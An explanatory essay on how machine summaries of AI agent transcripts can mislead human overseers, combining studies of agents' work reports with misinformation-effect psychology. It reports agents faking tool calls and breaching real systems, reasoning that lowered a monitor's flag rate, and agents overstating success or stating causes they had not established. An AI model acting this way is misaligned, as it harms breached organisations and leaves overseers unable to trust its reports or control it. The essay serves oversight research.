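# Can machine summaries of AI agent transcripts distort the judgment of human overseers?

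## What do overseers read when an agent's record is too long to read?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a command, the software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This continues for minutes or days, until the model stops and sends its user a closing message. Companies use agents to write code, run servers and probe computer systems for weaknesses. An agent's overseers are the people who review this work to approve, correct, investigate or stop it. The agent leaves a detailed record of what it did, but hardly anyone has time to read it, so overseers read a summary written by a model, often the agent itself.

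Such summaries can be wrong or incomplete, and they may also distort the reader's judgment. Since the 1970s, psychology experiments have shown that a misleading account can change what people remember of an event, and that a first estimate pulls later estimates towards it. These effects may not influence a professional who can easily open the full record in the same way. How far an overseer's verdict can be trusted when it is based on a summary depends on whether the effects occur in that setting and how strong they are.

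### The transcript and the action log

A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including the instructions, the messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. A tool call is one command to something outside the model, for example to open a file, run a test or send a web request. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of thousands of transcripts from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and can assign tasks to agents. Each transcript contains the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning text, every tool call with its result, and the number of tokens (word fragments) used at each step.

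The action log in a transcript is written by the surrounding software, not the agent, and records the agent's tool calls and their results as they happen. The agent's plans, running commentary and closing message are prose written by the same model whose conduct they describe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, call this prose the "narrative layer" and check it against the action log.

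That contrast holds in normal operation, but an agent can sometimes alter the action log. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the fakes they found were small trials and easy to spot. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the machines had reset. The action log is therefore the best evidence an overseer has, but it still needs checking when the agent had a motive and the means to alter it.

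An ordinary transcript is long but readable. The sessions that Richards and colleagues gathered average 45.6 tool calls, and the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed average about sixty. A patient developer could read one of those, but probably not ten a day. Other runs are much longer. In a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined runs that each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, one of which reached 1,881 actions. Wijk and colleagues had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens of English is around 750,000 words, or fifty hours of steady reading, and the three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

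### Who reviews, and what reaches them

The most common overseer is a user deciding whether to accept a piece of work. This user first reads a summary, a shorter text in which a model describes what a transcript contains. The summary is a self-report, meaning that the agent wrote it about its own work, and it is usually the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a developer who hands over a task, steps away, comes back to a message about files edited and tests run, perhaps glances at the changed lines, and moves on. They cite interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

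The interface can also shorten what overseers read. An agent on GitHub delivers a pull request, a proposed code change with a description. Richards and colleagues point out that a pull request contains the result but leaves out the process, including which files the agent read, which commands it ran, and what it did when the tests failed. The log contains all of that, but GitHub's web page displays it in abridged form. Other tools condense each step to a line. When a model writes that line, a user who seems to be watching the agent work is reading a summary.

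Early figures for the accuracy of self-reports are low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to leave out most actions, so this figure alone does not show that agents misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines a more worrying gap, between what an agent actually did and the broader outcome it claims. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what a reader can learn about the state of a task from the reports with what the reader can learn from the execution record.

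Even an overseer who opens the transcript may find summaries inside it. Some developers show a model-written summary instead of the model's raw reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on that reasoning. Anthropic does this by default, according to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the company's August 2026 risk report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich appear to have found the same practice in their data. Only 11.5% of sessions contained any "thinking" text, and its median length was 40 characters, which they interpret as a sign of summarised reasoning. In long runs, an agent whose working memory fills up also writes a summary for itself and continues from that. The 1,881-action run has two of these handoff summaries.

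Safety staff at AI companies are responsible for far more runs than they could open, and they mostly see flags. A flag is the shortest kind of summary, a program's mark that a transcript is worth a look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the summer of 2026, the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. In Anthropic's training pipeline, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed training environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

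An agent's narration can also affect what safety staff see by distorting a monitor's judgment before any person reads the transcript. After the incidents, Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the transcript of the 1,881-action run, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see this reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and the results. A person relying on the monitor with the reasoning included would probably have heard nothing about the run.

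Outside evaluators test models before or after release, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the tests that led it to report an incident of its own in August 2026. Incident investigators start work after something has gone wrong. Both may get fuller access than users do, and more material than they can handle. Wijk and colleagues report that they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to follow and spot-check.

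In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators judged its account substantially misleading. They asked a second analysis agent to review the behaviour, and it answered that the first account might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the proposal. Wijk and colleagues, whose job was to form an independent view, concluded that their own impressions were "likely colored" by the analysis agents' biases. This is a self-assessment without a comparison group, and they add that they could not have done an inquiry of this size by hand in the time they had.

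### A search through 481 million transcripts

The number of transcripts can be an obstacle to review as well as their length, as it was in a recent Anthropic investigation. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and two days later Anthropic began to look for similar events in its own security tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In each, a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

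The company had relied on AI agents to carry out the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They included a fourth incident, which dated from January. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), a news report, mentions the delay in finding it near the top. Readers of the July post could not have known that transcripts were missing, because a total of runs reviewed does not show whether others were left out.

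Anthropic then ran a second, much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

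A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 75 working years, so having people read them all was never an alternative to having Claude do it. It is harder to judge how much weight the negative result deserves. The search recovered four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle something unfamiliar. The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to catch an agent that did damage without leaving any.

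### Three reading positions

A smaller, invented example can help show how a summary affects a reader. An engineer asks an agent to migrate a company's database to a new server, and the run takes 400 steps. Around step 210, the agent finds a production credential, a password to the live system, in a configuration file and uses it, though nobody had given the agent that credential. About twenty steps later, it deletes a table of live data, then restores the table from a backup. In its self-report, the agent writes, "migration complete, one table restored after an error".

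Nothing in that sentence is false. It omits the credential altogether, and "an error" leaves open whose error it was.

If the engineer reads the sentence instead of the transcript, they have no memory of the run for it to distort. Their belief about the run comes from the sentence and whatever they fill in themselves. The psychological question is whether they rely on the sentence or look for further evidence, and whether they can notice that something is missing from a text that seems complete. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, is therefore relevant here. Omissions do the most harm in this case because the engineer has no reason to ask about what was left out. They might ask about the table after reading the word "error", but nothing in the report would lead them to ask about a password.

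A safety reviewer might read the same sentence *before* opening the transcript, and so start out expecting a routine migration with one mishap. This could lead to anchoring, in which a first figure or judgment influences later ones. The reviewer may look for the error and the repair, find both, and stop there, or may pass over step 210 on the assumption that the agent had permission to use the credential. If a colleague later corrects the summary, the first version may still affect what the reviewer infers, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. But a summary that narrows the search can still leave its reader better informed than no summary at all. Without the words "one table restored", a tired reviewer might never find the deletion among 400 steps.

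In the remaining position, the overseer reads the summary after the transcript. The risk here is the misinformation effect, in which people remember a witnessed event less accurately after reading or hearing a wrong account of it. An investigator might see in the transcript that the agent deleted the table, write up the case a week later from a summary that blames a server fault, and come to remember the fault instead of the agent's command. This position is the closest to the classic memory experiments. It is probably also the rarest in a pure form, because a transcript long enough to need a summary is unlikely to have been read in full first. Real reviews mix the three positions. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents pick out snippets for them to inspect by hand, so they read some passages directly, most of the material only in summary, and probably few passages without a description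 already in mind.

A witness to a car crash whose memory changes may have nothing to check it against, but an overseer can reopen the agent's record. Anthropic changed its mind about its three incidents after doing so. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. For the September assessment, its researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time and without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely products of real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have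 made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

Investigators can sometimes run the agent again from the same point to see whether it repeats its behavior. Outside investigators need permission to do this. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR asks for complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts but could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

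Because investigators can go back to the full record, the distortions that matter most are those that affect which steps they check. A false memory of step 230 does little damage if the investigator looks up that step before signing the report. A summary does more damage if it gives the investigator no reason to look, or points to the wrong fifty steps, because the investigator then doesn't read the steps that would correct the mistake.

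## How do machine summaries differ from the record?

A summary can depart from the transcript in several ways. The database migration can illustrate five of them, with a few details added. Suppose the agent began by posting a plan to read the configuration, change the connection settings, and then run the tests. It actually ran the tests before changing the settings, and it never compared the rows in the new database with those in the old one.

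| Departure | In the transcript | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent uses a production credential that nobody gave it | Nothing about a credential |
| Unsupported claim | No command compares the two databases | "All rows verified" |
| Softened wording | The agent deletes a table of live data | "One table restored after an error" |
| Added cause | The table disappears when the agent's own command runs | "A server timeout caused the loss of one table" |
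| Drift toward the plan | The agent runs the tests, then changes the settings | "Changed the settings and ran the tests" |

The engineer can check an unsupported claim, unlike an omission, by searching the action log. A search for a row comparison would find nothing. Drift toward the plan is harder to catch because the agent did both of the things it listed, but not in the order it listed them. The order matters here because the tests never ran against the new settings.

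### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. It holds 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each self-report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model decided the cases that the rules could not. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

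omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The mean omission rate was 0.906, so reports mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions on average. Much of this is due to the reports' length. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims can match at most 7% of 59 actions. For example, "edited all six configuration files" counts as one mention and five omissions.

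The researchers also measured recoverability, meaning how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. The model again served as the reader. It listed the types of action that the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command, and the researchers compared its list with the log using the F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that were listed. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the mean was 0.202. Length explains much of this figure too, since a list of four correct actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. The researchers had also told the model not to fill in steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, whereas a human developer would fill them in without thinking.

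It would be useful to know which actions a report omits, but these scores don't show that because they give a deleted table the same weight as a directory listing. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference far too small to serve as a warning.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* comes closer to answering this question by comparing agents' reports with the full execution record. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had agents work on 37 software problems in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model drew facts from the full record and turned them into questions, for example about failed attempts or open risks. Another model instance answered the questions twice, once from the agent's reports so far and once from the full record. Over 4,799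 questions, it scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record. On 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the fix worked, the gap at the last stage was still 34.8 percentage points, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk.

All the readers were models, and people checked only samples of the grading and of what the reports mentioned. The questions also came from the execution record, which favours a reader who has it, and some were about details that no supervisor would need. To test for this, the researchers had two models pick out the questions relevant to supervision. On the 125 that both picked, the scores were 91.4% and 55.3%, so the gap was almost as large as before.

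In one case, the agent had noticed that its change could crash a website for some users who changed their password and then opened the site on another device, but its reports never explained when this would happen. More often, reports mentioned a fact without enough detail to be useful, as in "One table restored after an error." Two human annotators reviewed 195 facts that the reports had failed to convey and estimated that such mentions accounted for 55% to 59% of the gap. Adding a bare mention of an event to a report did not improve readers' scores, but adding the evidence as well raised them by 19 points.

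Brevity does not explain all of the loss. Reports that a model rewrote from the full record, at about the same total length, scored eight points higher than the originals. There is also some evidence that the missing facts affect decisions. A model playing the supervisor changed its next instruction 19 points more often when the researchers gave it an unreported fact than when they gave it one it already had. Nobody has repeated that comparison with human supervisors.

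### Claims the transcript does not support

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* covers 435 work reports from SWE-chat. One researcher compared the reports with their transcripts, and a second verified the judgments. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not establish, and 57 contained three or more such claims. The standard was fairly generous to the agents, since the lack of a test did not by itself make a claim count as unfaithful.

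The same researchers analysed 339 other claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a real database migration, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes on any table that already had a certain kind of key. In another session, the agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version of the software. Both agents had done real work and could point to a real check with a good result, so a reader who looked up the check might well have looked no further.

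In 25 of the 339 claims, the agent presented a cause that it had not established. One agent was investigating why an application played no sound. A sub-agent, a second agent that it had asked for help, suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the first agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio and that this explained the silence, though nothing it had observed singled out that component. An unsupported cause could do more harm in an incident review than in everyday coding, because reviewers who think they know the cause have less reason to keep looking.

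The 339 claims include only mistakes that users noticed, so subtler kinds are probably under-represented. The same limit applies to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of these episodes. Objections became less frequent over the study period, which ended in April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

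These studies draw on the same dataset, SWE-chat, so they confirm one another less strongly than it may seem. It supplied the sessions for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study and for the 435 annotated reports, as well as more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used. Claude Code accounts for 83% of SWE-chat's sessions, so rates for other agents could be quite different.

### Softened wording and drift toward the plan

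Most of the evidence on softened wording comes from another field. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarise 2,500 customer service calls. GPT-4o, one of the 20, also labelled each turn of the calls and each statement in the summaries for features such as sentiment, urgency and whether the caller's problem was solved. On average, 81% of the labels present in a call also appeared in its summary. The figure was 83% for sentiment and 85% for the type of solution.

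Those scores measure how far a summary departs from a call, but not in which direction. In the paper's opening example, the summary made the customer sound *more* negative than they had been. So the study supports the claim that summaries change tone and severity, but not that they generally make them milder. For agent transcripts, the clearest case of softening comes from the Hugging Face investigation, where an analysis agent described a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious, though one case cannot show how common this is.

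There is more data on drift toward the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types. They then asked how much of the report's sequence also appears, in the same order, in the plan, and how much appears in the log. They call the difference "repair":

repair = (share of the report found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

In the migration case, the plan is read, write, execute, and the log is read, execute, write. The report, "changed the settings and ran the tests", is write, execute. The whole report appears in order in the plan, but only half appears in order in the log, where the two steps are reversed. Repair is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

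Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero and 39% of sessions had a positive score, so reports in general did not follow the plan more closely than the log. But repair rose with divergence, the share of the plan that did not appear in order in the log, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions that diverged most, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this trend follows from how repair is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no report can match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair cannot be positive. The finding for sessions where the agent dropped its plan is more informative, because nothing in the definition forces a report to resemble a dropped plan. The measure is still coarse, since most reports have only a handful of claims, and about one in five of the plan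 steps that the model extracted was not in the agent's text. The researchers do not know why the drift occurs, and they do not take it as evidence of intent.

Agents normally depart from their plans, and they abandoned 28% of their stated steps on average. This does not mean that the work is bad, since developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the divergence was large. But these departures make the report a less reliable guide to the order of events, which an investigator may need to work out what an agent knew when it acted.

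### Using a model to check the summary

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to catch inaccurate summaries by having a second model compare them with the transcript, but the method failed their check. They gave the model claims from the reports along with the session's actions, and it decided whether the actions supported each claim. The researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had found 67% of them supported, while the researchers found 36% supported.

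Most of the judge's errors were accepting unsupported claims. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims rejected in hand coding, but rejected only 7 of the 36 accepted in hand coding. A typical unsupported claim was "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers reported the judge's overall result, that 35% of claims were unsupported, but drew no conclusions from it.

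The 36% does not estimate how often agents' claims are true. The researchers drew the 99 claims from each of the judge's verdict categories, so the sample is not typical of all claims, and a statement such as "the bug is fixed" can be true even if no logged action shows it. The comparison does establish that this judge was lenient. The judge was a small model from the same family as most of the agents it was judging, and models are known to favour text from their own family.

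A stronger model with better instructions detects many more unfaithful claims. In the study of 435 reports, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It caught 60% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. When the instructions had it check for each known type of error and give evidence for each verdict, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It still missed about one in eight, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotators and the model may share some blind spots.

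When a checker flags a problem and cites a line from the log, the flag is useful even if the checker is mediocre, because the overseer can read the line and decide. Approval is much weaker evidence, since a lenient checker also approves many bad summaries. A general quality score may be even less useful. In the study of customer service calls, a model judge gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5, although they had lost about a fifth of the labels.

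### Summaries built on other summaries

The text an overseer reads may be based on earlier summaries from the same run. A mistake in a handoff summary can also change what the agent does next. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for summaries that included permissions nobody had given or restrictions nobody had imposed. The tasks were artificial office and coding jobs, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do.

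On fresh test tasks, one small open model included unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of its summaries, and another did so in 2.4%. The rates for unsupported permissions were 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. Two instances of Claude judged the summaries, but they read only those that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Two people who rechecked a sample found somewhat more errors than Claude had.

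Chu then used replay to test whether the false sentences affected the agent's behaviour. Chu restarted the next stage of the run several times from the same point, with the summary either as written or with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Removing false permissions cut the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 out of 120. There were none when the agent had its full history instead of a summary. Chu pooled these runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. For false restrictions, the main preplanned test found no significant effect on how often the agent asked for confirmation, and a follow-up found a fragile effect.

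In one run, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The handoff summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four replays. A reviewer who began reading after the handoff would have thought the agent had permission. The same could happen in the migration case if a handoff summary at step 200 contained the words "credentials in the configuration file are approved for use". Step 210 would then look authorised to anyone who did not read further back.

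Some of the false restrictions began as guesses. On the tasks Chu used for development, 46 of the 64 false restrictions followed earlier reasoning in which the agent had wondered whether it needed approval, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval". The summaries stated these guesses as requirements, much as the suggestion about the silent audio component was later stated as fact. Chu also describes two notices in which OpenAI reported more serious problems with handoff summaries written during training, including instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

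Agents also pass on the summaries they receive from sub-agents. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 14 models summarised sets of documents using only five-sentence summaries from a sub-agent. When the researchers replaced a main claim in a sub-agent's summary with a false one, the false claim reached the final answer in 40% of cases. Relying on the sub-agent was not unreasonable, since the models could not read the documents. But the false claim also reached the final answer in 27% of cases where the model had answered correctly without help.

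In the parts of the experiment that used web search and code execution, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false material. The researchers did not report a figure for sub-agents, but if warnings are equally rare there, an overseer at the end of such a chain would usually see a confident statement with no sign that it came from a summary the agent had never checked.

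Each extra rewriting can lose information and cannot restore any, unless the writer goes back to the source. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, express this with a standard result from information theory. If *S* is the original text and *S*ₙ is the version after *n* rewritings, each made only from the version before it, then

I(*S*; *S*ₙ) ≤ I(*S*; *S*ₙ₋₁)

where I measures how much one text reveals about the other. They also ran chains in which five people, or a model five times over, summarised a paragraph in 50 to 60 words, each seeing only the previous summary. Invented content built up quickly in the human chains, and the models kept the meaning better, although most of them were small by current standards. Replacing the models with human note-takers would therefore not solve the problem. It is more useful to go back to the action log at some point in the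 chain, because the inequality holds only while nobody does.

### What summarised reasoning hides

An agent's reasoning is often the only evidence of what it noticed before it acted. Anthropic shows a summary in place of that reasoning. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models also return only summaries to outside developers, according to Yang and colleagues. The open Qwen models return the full text.

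The same experiment gives an idea of how much summaries may leave out. In the arithmetic tasks, the researchers secretly altered the output of the agents' calculations, then examined the reasoning in runs where the agent had passed on the wrong number. For two Qwen models, the full reasoning was available. It mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and often included the correct value. The reasoning summaries for two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4% and 14% of runs, and those for two Gemini models did so in 60% and 67%.

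The GPT models may have noticed fewer problems, or they may have noticed just as many and the summaries left them out. An overseer who has only the summaries cannot tell which, and so cannot distinguish an agent that was fooled from one that suspected an error and reported the number anyway. In the migration case, the full reasoning at step 210 might read "this looks like the live password, and nobody said I could use it". A summary such as "locating credentials to continue the migration" would be accurate but would omit the evidence that the agent knew nobody had given it permission.

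Full reasoning can also mislead, as Claude Mythos 5's references to a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor. It is still useful evidence of what a model considered if the overseer compares it with the action log. An overseer who has only a summary cannot make that comparison properly, because a doubt missing from the summary may also have been missing from the reasoning, or another model may have dropped it when shortening the text.

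## Can a wrong summary change what a reader remembers?

An investigator who saw an agent's command delete a table could later read a summary that wrongly gives a server timeout as the cause, and come to remember the timeout. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and first studied it with films of car crashes.

### Broken glass and stop signs

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer of the University of Washington reported the founding experiments in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb that described the collision. The average estimate was just over 40 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed" and about 32 when it was "contacted".

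A loaded verb could raise speed estimates without changing anyone's memory of the film, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with a delay. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked 50 about the speed using "smashed" and 50 using "hit". They didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. The verb had a clear effect, though about two-thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

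Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, then tested a detail that participants had actually seen. Their slides showed a red Datsun at a junction, where it hit a pedestrian. Half of the participants saw a stop sign at the junction, and half saw a yield sign (the American version of a give way sign). They then filled in a questionnaire, in which a question about whether another car had overtaken the Datsun mentioned in passing either the sign they had seen or the wrong one. After a short break, everyone chose between a slide with a stop sign and a slide with a yield sign. Participants were right 75% of the time if the questionnaire had mentioned the correct sign, but only 41% of the time if it had mentioned the wrong one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

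The full series had 1,242 participants across five experiments and a pilot, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). The misleading detail did more harm when participants encountered it just before the test than right after the slides. By then, their memory of the slides had had time to fade, while the false detail was fresh.

### What happens to the original memory?

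Loftus and her colleagues concluded that people build later information into their memory of an event, and that this information may replace what they originally remembered. If so, an overseer who accepts a false cause from a summary could permanently forget the true one, however hard they tried to recall it.

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, argued that the experiments would give the same results even if nobody's memory had changed. Many people never take in a road sign, so at the test they have to guess, and about half guess right. But if they have since read that there was a yield sign, they have a reason to choose it. Accuracy in the misled group then falls below 50%, although nobody in it has forgotten anything.

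To separate the two explanations, McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the test. Participants saw slides of an office theft that included a tool, such as a hammer, and some then read an account that called it a screwdriver. On the usual test, a choice between hammer and screwdriver, 72% of answers were correct without the misleading account and 37% with it. Other participants chose between a hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. Anyone who had forgotten the hammer would have had to guess, so the misled group should have scored much lower than the group that had not been misled, but the scores were 72% and 75%.

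This was strong evidence that most of the effect came from participants filling gaps in their memory, but it did not rule out some real memory loss. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) pooled later experiments that used the changed test and found that misled participants scored a few percentage points lower than the others.

Another explanation is that people keep both details but lose track of where each came from. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from "source monitoring". Lindsay and Johnson (1989) had people look at a picture of an office and then read a description that included objects not in the picture. When misled participants were asked only whether each object had been in the picture, they often said yes to objects they had only read about. When they were asked whether they had seen each object, read about it, or both, the effect disappeared. They had the information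 to answer correctly but did not use it when asked the simpler question.

People confuse two sources more easily when the sources are similar. Lindsay (1990) truthfully told participants that a description they had heard was wrong on the points in the test, and that they should report only what they had seen in the slides. Participants who had heard the description in a different voice and two days after the slides could mostly exclude its false details. Those who had heard it in the same voice, soon after the slides, often reported the false details anyway.

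### Twenty AI summaries of a collision

Until recently, psychologists nearly always wrote the misleading account in such experiments. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) instead used a summary written by a language model. They first measured how accurate such summaries are, using two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

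The researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe each clip five times, which gave 20 summaries. They asked the models for at least 300 words of neutral, factual description with nothing invented. According to SmarterArticles, every summary contained 7 to 21 errors, and 60% included material that was not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers had listed as central. Nineteen of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. In one summary, the pedestrian shifted position slightly and never entered the road.

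Two clips and one prompt cannot establish a general error rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025. But larger tests on real footage have also found many errors. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), an evaluation of models that describe police body-camera video, found that even among models that ranked well, 13.6% to 29.5% of reported events had no support in the footage. These models also attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of spoken remarks to the wrong person. Neither set of figures applies directly to agent transcripts, which are mostly text, but the kinds of failure resemble those in coding agents' reports.

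### Reading the wrong sign

In the second part of the study, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip, including one about which sign had been at the junction. According to *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, 331 of the 360 American adults who began completed both sessions, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 328 who passed an attention check.

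Of the people who had read a summary with the correct sign, 83.6% answered the question about the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a summary with the wrong sign. This 39-point gap is close to the 34-point gap that Loftus and colleagues found in 1978.

For the comparison, the researchers edited one of ChatGPT's better summaries into two versions that differed only in which sign they named. Neither model had made the sign error itself. The study therefore measures how a specific, plausible error affects a reader, not how often real summaries have that effect. The most common fault in the 20 unedited summaries was omission, which the memory experiment did not test. Omissions may also affect memory, since Wright, Loftus and Hall (2001) found that people were less likely to recall or recognise a scene after a later account had left it out.

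The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, which made no significant difference. Of the people who read the wrong sign, 46.3% answered correctly if they believed the text came from an AI and 43.4% if they believed it came from a person. With roughly 80 people in each group, the study could have missed a benefit of ten or even fifteen points from believing the text came from an AI, so it rules out only a large benefit. The researchers also found no significant link between the effect and how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

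### Did the summary change anyone's memory?

Every participant read a summary, so the experiment has no baseline score from people who read none. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection therefore applies here too, and a short calculation shows how much it matters.

Suppose that a share *m* of participants remember the sign and answer correctly whatever the summary says. Of the rest, a share *g* choose the sign that the summary named, and the others guess, with half of them guessing right. After an accurate summary, the people who follow it are all correct. After a misleading one, they are all wrong. This gives

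accuracy after an accurate summary = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 + *g*)/2

accuracy after a misleading summary = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)/2

Adding the two lines gives 1 + *m*, so *m* = 0.836 + 0.448 − 1, or about 0.28. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − *m*)*g* = 0.388, so *g* is about 0.54. For every 100 readers in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| Readers | Correct after an accurate summary | Correct after a misleading summary |
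|---|---|---|
| 28 remember the sign | 28 | 28 |
| 39 do not remember it and follow the summary | 39 | 0 |
| 33 do not remember it and guess | about 16 | about 16 |
| All 100, allowing for rounding | about 84 | about 45 |

The results are therefore consistent with the summary having damaged no memories. On this account, most participants had not retained the sign, and about half of those took it from the text.

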